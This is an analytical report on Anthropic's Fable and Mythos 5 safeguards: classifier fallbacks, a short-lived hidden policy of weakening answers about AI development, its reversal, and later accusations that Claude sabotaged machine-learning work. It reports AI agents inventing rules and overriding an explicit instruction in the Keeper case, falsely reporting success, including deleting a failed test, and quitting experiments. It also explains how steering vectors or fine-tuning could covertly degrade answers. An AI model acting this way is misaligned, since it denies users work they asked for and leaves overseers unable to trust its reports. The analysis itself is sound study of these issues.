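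According to the launch post, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate could be much higher for some customers, depending on their work. For example, the average would still be below 5% if 4% of sessions were biology research and all of them fell back, while no other sessions were flagged. Anthropic now advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. Benchmarks with many questions on these subjects can also trigger fallbacks far more often than ordinary use does.

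Anthropic counted sessions, not requests. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of requests at random, as in the invented example, would interrupt about a third of 20-request sessions. Fable's classifiers must either flag a much smaller share of requests than that or concentrate their flags in relatively few sessions. The published figure does not show which, or how many of the flags were mistakes.

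Anthropic's apps switch flagged requests to Opus by default. They notify the user of the change and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flag pauses the conversation.

By default, the API refuses flagged requests rather than sending them to another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* told developers at launch that a refused request would return a successful response with the stop reason "refusal" rather than an error. A program that checks only for errors could therefore pass an empty answer on to its users. The response also identifies which classifier declined the request. Customers who want a fallback have to set one up, either by naming up to three substitute models or by letting Anthropic choose one based on the subject of the request.

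This difference between the apps and the API is reasonable. Someone using a chat app mostly wants an answer and can read the label. A company using the API may have tested its product on a particular model, and an answer from a different one could cause problems that its customers discover before the company does.

According to Anthropic's documentation, only a safety classifier can trigger the API fallback. If Fable is overloaded, customers get an error, even if they have set up a fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, they get the original refusal. Under these rules, Anthropic cannot use the fallback to save computing power at busy times, which is what many customers suspected it of doing with Claude Code.

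### Retuning the classifiers

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Fable returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

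Anthropic accepts false alarms like these as part of what it calls a "safety margin". Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. They also block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually get only those requests through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

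Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable had identified in the Amazon report. The margin in July's new classifier therefore keeps Fable from doing some work that weaker models could already do, and it interrupts some programmers who are fixing ordinary bugs.

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August and now says it covers a large fraction of the biology questions the company considers dual-use, including virology, toxicology and drug design. That sounds narrower than the launch policy, which covered most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic has also changed which model answers flagged requests. It applies the same rules to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

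| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Copying the model | Opus 4.8 answers | Requests to extract its reasoning get no answer |
| Developing large language models | Fable 5 answers, with hidden limits | Opus 5 answers |

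Anthropic dropped the hidden limits in the last row during launch week, according to Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

Opus 5 has its own classifiers, so it may also block a request passed down from Fable. For cybersecurity requests, Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" to reduce false alarms on these models, so two customers who ask the same question may get answers from different models. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 also has a permitted substitute, the older Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

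### Fallback or refusal

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The argument is sound if nearly all flagged requests are harmless, because most of the people affected then get a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Since each false alarm does less damage, the provider can also use a broader filter. Anthropic says it accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable as soon as it safely could.

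That convenience may also reduce the pressure to fix the filter, because customers may be less likely to complain about a slightly worse answer than about a refusal.

People who work in the restricted fields lose much more than the average customer. A Reddit user quoted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* wrote that all their questions went to Opus 4.8, although they were "just doing software security research". The rerouting was probably intended, since the ambiguous work that Anthropic deliberately blocks includes searching for vulnerabilities.

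Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the fallback model's rates, which addresses part of the complaint about paying for one model and getting another. But under its late-2026 rules, it also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those from the biology classifier. A biologist with a harmless question can therefore pay Fable's rates for the refusal and then Opus's rates for the answer. Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the charge applies to the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates.

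The case for fallback is weakest for long tasks. If a flag interrupts Fable while it is sending an answer, the API gives the fallback model the text written so far but not the reasoning behind it. Opus models also cannot read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produced earlier in the conversation. In March 2026, Claude Code users saw how badly a model can work without a record of why it made its earlier edits. A refusal would at least stop the job and let the programmer decide whether a weaker model should finish it.

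## Hidden weakening of answers about AI development

Claude Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing large language models, but Anthropic planned to make its help less effective without telling customers. This is the clearest documented case of hidden weakening, because the company described the practice in writing on the day it began. Anthropic promised to tell customers whenever a request about cybersecurity, biology or copying the model went to a weaker model.

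The description appeared on 9 June 2026 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a 319-page document on the models' abilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved much of the original. The original passage gave three examples of the work Anthropic was targeting: building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of a model's training), building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing specialised chips for AI models.

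Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness "through methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and that these "safeguards will not be visible to the user". The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and leave the vast majority of coding work unaffected.

### How the methods can weaken an answer

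The system card named these methods without explaining how Anthropic applied them. Engineers normally use all three to improve or study models, but they could also be used to make a model's answers worse. Suppose an engineer is training a model on 500 chips. After a day of steady progress the error rate jumps, and the engineer sends Fable the logs and asks why. To answer well, Fable would need to find the likely cause in the logs and tell the engineer what to change.

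*Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives. The provider could add an instruction to stick to general principles, or remove part of the logs. The model might then list the textbook causes of a jump in error, such as corrupted data or too high a learning rate. The answer would be true and well written, and the engineer would have no sign that the model could have found the actual fault.

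A *steering vector* changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes each token. Researchers can find a direction in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as expertise. One way is to run the model on many expert answers and many superficial ones, then subtract the average activations for the superficial answers from the average for the expert ones. If that difference is *v* and the activations at some layer are *h*, the provider can replace *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets how strongly to push away from expertise. The provider has to tune *α*, because a small push could make answers shallower while leaving the grammar and tone intact, but a large one can make the model incoherent.

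*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* adds a small number of trained weights to a model. In a common version called LoRA, engineers keep an original table of weights *W* unchanged and train two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA* instead. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. A provider could train these extra weights on mediocre answers to questions about AI training and load them only for flagged requests, so that the model would answer everything else as before.

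Anthropic would still have labeled the answer "Fable 5" whichever method it used. For fine-tuning, that label would have been questionable, because Anthropic commits to keeping one fixed set of weights and configuration behind each model name. Less than seven weeks earlier, the company had written about Claude Code, "We never intentionally degrade our models." The plan is also hard to reconcile with that statement, because limiting a model's effectiveness on chosen subjects is intentional, even if it affects very few requests.

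### What is still unknown

The words "such as" leave open whether Anthropic used all three methods, only one of them, or something else as well. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the answers became, or whether it chose requests by subject alone or also by customer.

The traffic estimate also doesn't show how often the affected customers received weakened answers. Suppose they made up 0.1% of organisations and sent 0.1% of all traffic. The safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of all traffic, it would have weakened only 1%. Anthropic gave no figure for their share of traffic, or for how many of the flags it expected to be mistakes. The estimate was also a forecast, because Anthropic made it before the public had used the model.

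Nobody appears to have published an answer and shown that Anthropic weakened it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, explained that a user could receive a weakened answer without knowing it, but based this on the system card rather than an actual case. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, wrote that the policy "discreetly hamstrung researchers". If Anthropic's estimate was right, the company probably did weaken some people's answers.

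Proof would have been difficult to get. A tester would have needed the same request answered with and without the safeguard, and probably only Anthropic could have arranged that. Testers also had very little time. By the company's account, the hidden version was in public use for at most three days, since Anthropic promised to start making the safeguard visible in launch week and suspended all access to Fable on 12 June because of the export controls.

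The best evidence that the safeguard could impair the model comes from Anthropic's revised system card. Anthropic reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5 that resembled "answer thrashing", a known problem in which a model goes back and forth between answers. Anthropic launched a later version, so this doesn't show what customers experienced. It also doesn't support the November 2026 claims that Claude sabotages work.

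### Slowing other developers

Anthropic's main argument was about safety. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other companies build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Advice on a training pipeline harms nobody by itself, but it could help a careless company release a dangerous model sooner.

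The system card's measurements partly support this argument. In one test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable, achieved an average speedup of about 70 times, compared with about 33 times for Opus 4.8. A rival developer could therefore gain something from Fable that it could not get from Anthropic's next best model. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and that AI help was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

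Anthropic was already measuring a meaningful acceleration of its own work, so Willison was too dismissive when he wrote that the justification "still feels pretty science-fiction" to him. But those measurements are not evidence of an emergency that could justify deceiving customers.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a stronger objection. Goldman reported that he pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its being a safer developer than the companies it was holding back. That may be true of some of them, but Anthropic made that judgment itself.

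Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that safety also depends on people outside the few leading labs being able to study AI and spread its use. A measure that makes their work harder could therefore reduce safety as well as competition. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Fable would tell people using AI to study Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part. Anthropic's examples were much narrower, but a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not have checked whether the safeguard had caused it.

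Anthropic also argued that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the rule through the model would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This makes practical sense, since a company that ignores the terms may also open new accounts after Anthropic closes its old ones. But a provider can also enforce its terms by refusing requests or banning customers, and then the customer knows that the terms are being enforced. The subject of a request is also a poor guide to whether someone is breaking the rule, since an engineer who designs AI chips may have no plans to train a language model.

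Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". He thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use talk of safety "to justify monopolistic behavior". Lambert also thought it had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. He asked why, if AI development were one of the company's safety priorities, it had not built a classifier that openly sent these requests to a weaker model, as it had for biology.

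Neither of them could show Anthropic's motive, and a company can have both commercial and safety reasons for the same decision. Commercial interest alone also doesn't explain the secrecy, because Anthropic's limits on distillation protect its business too, and it had made those visible from the start.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards only when it stopped hiding them. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company wrote that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, "which takes time to get right". It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, which let it release Fable quickly "with very few false positives".

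Suppose someone probes a classifier with 20 rewordings of a forbidden request, and each has a 10% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one gets through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the safeguard is visible, they know immediately which one worked and can write more like it, whereas if it is hidden, they have 20 plausible answers and must work out which are good. A provider that uses a visible safeguard may therefore need to flag many harmless requests that are close to the forbidden ones, so that small changes in wording don't help. When Anthropic changed its policy, it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives.

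The argument has merit, but hiding the safeguard protects least against the most capable rivals. A company that can train a frontier model can run Fable's suggested code and measure whether training gets faster, or ask another developer's model the same question. A student or a small research group is much less likely to notice a weakened answer.

The argument also leaves out the harm to people whose requests Anthropic never touched. Suppose an AI engineer finds 10% of the model's normal answers disappointing, and the safeguard weakens the answers to 1% of the engineer's requests, making all of those disappointing too. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 disappoint because of the safeguard and 99 for ordinary reasons. The engineer can't tell which 10 of the 109 were weakened. Another engineer whose requests never triggered the safeguard would get about 100 disappointing answers and have the same doubt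 about them. This doubt is especially damaging in research, where a poor result might mean that an idea is bad or that the safeguard weakened the answer.

Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. Users' reports helped Anthropic find the faults in Claude Code, but if a hidden safeguard had wrongly flagged a customer's request, the customer would have had no specific fault to report. The promise of very few false positives therefore rested on Anthropic's own count, and the secrecy removed one of the main ways to find errors in it.

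Hidden weakening also made safety monitoring harder. The system card discusses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies without anyone's instruction. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because staff at those companies would probably notice "clumsy or inexplicable actions". But if Anthropic were secretly weakening Claude's work on the same kind of research, anything odd those staff saw would have had another possible explanation.

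The policy also conflicted with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", or giving a worse answer on purpose and letting the person believe that Claude could do no better. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but by default it should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

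These rules govern Claude's conduct, not Anthropic's. A model that Anthropic has weakened with a steering vector may still be giving the best answer it can in that state, in which case it isn't sandbagging. Prompt modification is harder to excuse. If the added text told Claude to give less help without saying so, Anthropic would have been instructing Claude to do what the constitution forbids. Either way, the customer receives a deliberately worse answer that looks like the model's best. Lambert, judging from the user's side, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned AI".

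The constitution lets Claude decline without giving its reasons. Anthropic could similarly have reduced the problem of probing by telling customers that it was limiting an answer, but not what had triggered the limit. People could still have tested different wordings, but the notice would have revealed less than a detailed refusal.

### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. By 11 June Anthropic had dropped the hidden safeguard. It told Wired and Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for "not getting the balance right".

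| | Policy of 9 June | Policy announced by 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answers a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Fable 5, weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| What an app user sees | An ordinary answer | A notice of the switch |
| What an API customer receives by default | An ordinary answer | A refusal with a reason |
| Published estimate of reach | About 0.03% of traffic | None in the revised system card |

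Anthropic apologized for hiding the restriction but kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have stopped limiting these requests. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, wrote that he had expected Anthropic to restrict researchers' access eventually, and that the silent manipulation had damaged his trust more than an open restriction would have. He wanted the company to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards.

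Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the changes at the front. It replaced the description of the hidden safeguard with one of the visible fallback. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models running with the earlier safeguard, saying the note was no longer relevant. The new version still mentions the earlier safeguard, calling it a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but no longer names the three methods or gives the 0.03% estimate. Readers who want the original wording have to rely on copies made by people such as Willison and Lambert. Anthropic published further corrections on 25 June, but none changed this account.

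The document kept one part of the original account, which describes how Anthropic examined the hidden safeguard's implications for *model welfare* before the launch. Model welfare concerns whether AI systems have experiences or interests that people should take into account. When early prototypes of the safeguard made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, the model also showed what Anthropic called apparent distress. The company then tracked distress through the model's behaviour and measurements of its activations, and found no increase with the version of the safeguard it launched.

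Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguard and asked for its views. The model's answers raised "various concerns", and Anthropic reported that it had resolved the central ones by launch. In three longer interviews about its situation, the model asked for welfare checks on changes to its internals while it was running, and specifically mentioned Fable. It preferred the visible fallback that came later, but still expressed some concerns about it.

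The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos*, doubted the finding that the launched version caused no extra distress, and argued that Anthropic should have taken the model's objections as a warning not to try the safeguard at all. Both points are hard to judge. Anthropic published few details of the objections, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned secrecy towards users or interference with the model. Anthropic also trains Claude on the values in its constitution, so objections to a hidden safeguard would be unsurprising whether or not the model has any welfare to protect. The interviews do show that staff were discussing the safeguard's effects, and had received criticism of it, before the public saw it.

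### What the disclosure was worth

Anthropic deserves some credit for revealing the safeguard. Nobody outside the company had detected it, and the passage stated plainly that users would not be told. Publication also had a quick effect. A reader quoted the passage in a Hacker News thread titled *System Card* 52 minutes after someone posted the document there, and two days later Anthropic had dropped the policy.

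The passage was in the introduction, in a short section on new safeguards that starts on page 13 of the revised version, so critics' description of it as buried is only partly fair. But the executive summary mentions only the limits on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and few customers would read further in a document of more than 300 pages.

The launch post, which far more customers were likely to read, was misleading. Lambert quotes its claim that in sessions with no fallback, Fable's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". The hidden safeguard involved no fallback, so this claim covered the sessions it weakened. The claim may have been a reasonable description of the average session, but it would mislead a customer who was building a pretraining pipeline.

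A customer who read the passage in the 319-page system card could take that work to another company's model, but could not tell from the card which answers to distrust. When OpenAI rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex requests, subscribers could find the substitute model's name in the logs. A Fable customer's logs would have shown only the name of the model they had requested.

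## Limits set in training, and the claims that Claude sabotages work

After Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguard in June 2026, it limited Claude's help with AI development in another way, by holding back some of a later model's research skills during training. It released that model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and announced the limit in the launch post. About two weeks later, users began accusing Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects, and some suspected that the June policy had never ended.

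### A limit in the weights

A limit set in training is part of the model's weights, so it applies to every customer who uses them, and the provider can't switch it off for one account or topic without serving a different model. A limit applied while serving, such as a safety classifier, can depend on the topic or the account, and the provider can lift it for someone it trusts.

One way a developer could set such a limit is to leave out practice on particular tasks. Models gain much of their skill through practice, in which they attempt tasks, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Without practice at writing fast code for AI chips, a model would probably improve less at that than at everything else, though some improvement would carry over from its general programming ability.

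This approach leaves no classifier for people to probe. It is also less precise, because speeding up a weather simulation takes many of the same skills as speeding up the training of a language model. A classifier can at least take the stated purpose into account, whereas a skill the model lacks is unavailable for both tasks.

A model's weights don't have access to a customer's account, but its output depends on the text of the prompt. A developer could in principle train a model to do worse work whenever a prompt suggests that the customer is building a rival model. That would be sabotage, which is different from a general lack of skill.

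### What Anthropic announced for Fable 5.2

Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, quotes the relevant passages of the launch post.

| What Anthropic did | Work it named |
|---|---|
| Held the model to about the level of Opus 5.5 | Optimising kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips) and improving the architectures of large language models |
| Left the model's abilities alone | Agentic coding, hardware development, and traditional AI or machine-learning research, including interpretability |
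| Sends requests visibly to Opus 5 | A small set of topics, including kernels for certain nonstandard chips |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model, so the limit also applies to vetted customers. Access to Mythos relaxes the filters on cybersecurity and biology but doesn't restore a skill the weights lack. In June, Jeremy Howard had objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. A limit in the weights partly answers his objection, but only if Anthropic's own researchers use the same weights.

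Anthropic had more reason to worry about faster AI development in November than in June. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). But the limit does little to slow a developer who can use another company's model. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

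Customers may have trouble telling whether the limits apply to their work. Suppose a student changes the attention layers of a small language model to make it better at reading medical notes. That could count as traditional machine-learning research, which Anthropic says it did not limit, or as improving an architecture, which it did. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, and adds that Anthropic can't rule out effects on work that users consider ordinary.

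The fallback is easier to recognise than the training limit. An API customer whose request might help build a competing model gets a refusal in the category "frontier_llm", and Anthropic warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. The training limit produces no such notice, because the model is answering as well as it can. Someone who chose Fable 5.2 for kernel work without reading the launch post could pay extra for a model no better at it than Opus 5.5.

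Anthropic's system card may help explain what users were seeing. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to the card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who left the model working overnight and found that it had run nothing would have good reason to complain. But the percentage alone doesn't show why the model stopped. If Opus 5.5 quit as often on the same tests, the training limit would be an unlikely cause. It also matters whether the model told the user that it had run nothing, because if it did, it wasted the user's time but didn't deceive them.

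### The accusations

On 24 November Pietro Schirano, head of the software company MagicPath and a former contract engineer at Anthropic, wrote on X that if people used Claude models for research, "they'll try to sabotage the work at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) explains that he meant machine-learning research. Schirano also wrote that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" without explaining it. He released a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for an AI agent, that sent machine-learning research to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon instead.

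Schirano's post gave an experienced user's impression, supported by an apology from the model. It did not include the full session record, which would show the instructions, each change Claude made and the reasons it gave at the time. It also did not compare Claude with Astra or Neon on the same task.

Two days later the developer Astropulse posted a comparison that reached 1.2 million views. According to KIberblick, the comparison placed a model that Claude had been training for 24,000 steps beside one that Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse, who had been sceptical of the accusation, considered this confirmation. Gemini also audited the developer's other projects and reported "active decisions" to slow down their tools.

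The training curves are better evidence than an apology, but a single pair of runs can differ for many reasons. Even the step counts may not be comparable, because a model learns from a batch of examples in each step, and the batch size depends on how the training is set up. With 32 examples per batch, 24,000 steps cover 768,000 examples. With 256 per batch, 4,000 steps cover 1,024,000, so the run with fewer steps would have used more data. A poor choice of batch size or learning rate could also make Claude's model worse without any intent to harm it. To rule that out, Astropulse would have needed to give both systems the same starting code and instructions, repeat the runs several times and publish the complete records.

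The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, and had little to do with AI research. He wrote on 27 and 28 November that Claude had removed users' skin-tone preferences from Keeper's attraction model and sabotaged a separate model that estimated IQ. Faisal (2026) describes the evidence in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*. An audit by Gemini 4 Neon found rules in the production code that treated skin tone as a protected field. Kozloski also shared a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code, in which a member gave high priority to both light skin and blue eyes. The code discarded both preferences, although the new rules restricted only skin tone.

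Keeper calculated that the fault silently discarded preferences about looks for about 6.5% of the members who had written them. If 40% of all members had written such preferences, for example, the fault would have affected 2.6% of the membership.

The unit test shows what the code did, but Kozloski relied on excerpts from Claude's logs, Slack messages and the history of code changes to explain why. By his account, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked Claude on 20 October to include both members' ethnicities in the model, and Claude agreed. An hour later a sub-agent, a copy of Claude working on part of the task, labelled ethnicity a protected trait and blocked its use unless the company's leadership approved. About half an hour later, another sub-agent extended the block to skin tone.

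On 22 October Claude recorded that the restriction would stand unless the machine-learning lead objected, and then left skin tone out of a shortened Slack update to leadership. Later that day it told an engineer to keep members' skin-tone preferences while another sub-agent was removing them. On 19 November it drafted an update confirming that all stated preferences were working.

If these excerpts are representative, Claude overrode a clear instruction and gave the company false information about it. That would be a serious failure, whatever one thinks of a dating service that sorts people by race. But Kozloski selected the excerpts, and he was still assembling evidence for the IQ claim when Faisal wrote. He offered to show the material to independent researchers by sharing his screen, which would help them check the quotations. They would need the full logs to see what he had left out,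 and they would need to repeat the task with other models to see whether the behaviour was specific to Claude.

### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Arbus, a member of Anthropic's communications team according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), answered Schirano the next day. He wrote, "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time," and mentioned the training limit on Fable 5.2. This makes sense as a denial of hidden weakening, but taken literally it is too broad, because the visible fallback to Opus 5 also happens at serving time and gives some customers a weaker model.

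In a longer post on 27 November, Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" and that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card, which described the hidden safeguard. He suggested that many of the new reports were cases of "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". He said this was not specific to machine learning and also happened with Opus 5.5, which did not have Fable 5.2's training changes. He recommended asking Claude to review its rules and remove unnecessary ones, and asked affected users to send Anthropic their session IDs.

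Overcaution fits the first part of Kozloski's timeline well. A sub-agent made up a rule, another extended it, and Claude kept following it after a human asked for the opposite. Overcaution doesn't explain why Claude told leadership that every preference was working. The sub-agents may have lost track of each other's changes, or Claude may have concealed the restriction, and excerpts are not enough to tell which. Asking Claude to list its rules helps only a user who suspects it has made some.

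Coding agents falsely report success often enough that a false report does not point to a special motive such as sabotage. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. At a 2% rate, a team that ran 100 independent sessions would have an 87% chance of at least one severe misrepresentation (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

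Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, rejected Arbus's reply. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) reports that he argued that silently making a model worse at tasks that compete with its maker's business is sabotage, and that an openly stated refusal is different, though not good. Sweeney's description of sabotage fits the June safeguard. It fits Fable 5.2 less well, because Anthropic announced the limit on the day of release. However, the announcement doesn't appear in the sessions where the limit applies, so a customer can run into the limit without having heard of it.

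### Models that make many choices

Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, offered another explanation. Developers train models to make assumptions and carry on because users dislike being interrupted with questions. A model may make hundreds of choices in a session and produce more work than anyone can review. Users who agree with the choices are pleased, but those who discover a bad one days later may suspect sabotage.

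He had run into this himself during some unusual experiments. Claude would treat an offhand remark, or a question he had meant to save for later, as an instruction and silently change several variables in the next run. He then had to find the changes and repeat the work. He wrote a skill telling Claude to base hypotheses on observations and change one thing at a time, which largely fixed the problem. He had seen similar behaviour in GPT and GLM models, and even in models with their safety training removed.

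A written instruction probably wouldn't stop a model that was trying to ruin an experiment, and it couldn't restore a skill missing from the weights. His experience therefore suggests that ordinary misunderstandings cause at least some of the trouble. But he gave no counts, and he didn't claim to know what had happened in other people's sessions. In the Keeper case, the logs allegedly show Claude acting against an explicit request, which goes further than making a choice nobody requested.

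### Confessions and audits

Several accusers asked Claude why it had made a bad decision and treated its apology as an admission. Breunig argues that the apology proves nothing, because a model confronted after a long, disappointing session will almost always apologise, even for a good choice. He suggests testing this by confronting a model after it has done excellent work.

Suppose Claude sabotages 1% of the sessions that disappoint users and, when confronted, admits to sabotage in 99% of those sessions and in 90% of the others. An admission then raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to only 1.1%. Admissions would have to be much rarer in sessions without sabotage to be informative.

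A model also has no dependable way to examine why its weights produced an earlier answer. It bases its explanation on the conversation, including any accusation the user has made. Asking the model to explain an answer can still be useful if the reply points to something the user can check. Breunig notes that the question often brings up a stray piece of text from hundreds of lines earlier that had influenced the model.

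A different problem with an audit by another model is that it can mistake harmless choices for sabotage. If nobody sabotaged a project, but Gemini reviews 400 choices in it and wrongly flags 5% of them, it will still report 20 "active decisions". The user may also have asked it to look for sabotage, and it can determine what the code does much more easily than why Claude wrote it that way. Google also competes with Anthropic, though nobody has shown that this affects Gemini's audits.

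Audits can still find real faults. Keeper's audit led to a unit test that anyone with the code could run, and that test is much stronger evidence than the auditor's opinion. To judge whether Claude's choices are unusually suspicious, a tester could shuffle projects by several models, remove the models' names, and have the auditor review every project with the same neutral instructions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

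The first controlled test appeared within days. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, Du (2026) used two tasks: writing faster kernels and repairing a planted bug in a script that trained a small language model. For each task, Du kept the model the same and changed only what Claude Code was told about its output. In one version, Claude was told that the code would become training data for a new model. In another, it was also told that no human would review the code.

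In Du's early results, with eight kernel designs, Claude's success rate was 92% for the plain task and 69% when the code was unreviewed training data. But 39% of the sessions in the second group hit the 20-minute time limit, compared with 5% in the first. In a larger run with 36 designs, the gap shrank to 7%, and the data were consistent with anything from a 25% decline to an 11% improvement.

Du then extended the study to 855 sessions, which Zafar summarises in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (2026). With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten kernels passed under every description, and Claude repaired the planted bug in all 162 attempts. When told that its code was unreviewed training data, Claude worked 25% longer and took 22% more turns. When told that the code was training data but that a staff engineer would check every line, it did not take longer. This suggests that Claude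 worked more because nobody else would check the code, not because the code was for a new model. A model secretly holding back would be more likely to do less work.

The study doesn't settle the accusations. KIberblick points out that the earlier version tested only Opus 5.5, so it could not measure the limit on Fable 5.2. KIberblick also notes that this version included no tasks unrelated to AI and no models from other companies. The planted bug was fixed in every session, so that task was too easy to show differences in quality. Comments in the first kernel test also revealed the purpose of the study.

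A fuller experiment would use Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and at least two models from other developers. Each model would be given kernel work, ordinary programming, and long machine-learning projects that involve many choices. Testers would describe the same kernel as part of a rival's language model in some sessions and part of a weather simulation in others, which would change the purpose but not the skill required. Every session would start from identical files, with the same tools and a generous time limit.

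Testers would log which model answered each request so they could analyse visible fallbacks to Opus 5 separately. Software would grade the finished work, as in Du's study, where a kernel counted only if it compiled, gave correct results on fresh inputs and ran faster than the original. Zafar recommends recording a check that never finished as unknown, not as a pass or a failure. The testers would then compare the grades with the model's reports, and repeat some long sessions after deleting the rules the model had made for itself.

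| Explanation | Effect of describing the work as a rival's AI model | Other results that would support it | What the session record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Worse work than for the weather simulation | Other developers' models show no such drop | Harmful changes that the model reports as normal work |
| Overcaution | Worse work only where the description prompts a new rule | Deleting the rule fixes the problem, including on tasks unrelated to AI | A self-made rule before the bad change |
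| Training limit | None | Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 at ordinary programming but not at kernels | Honest attempts that fall short |
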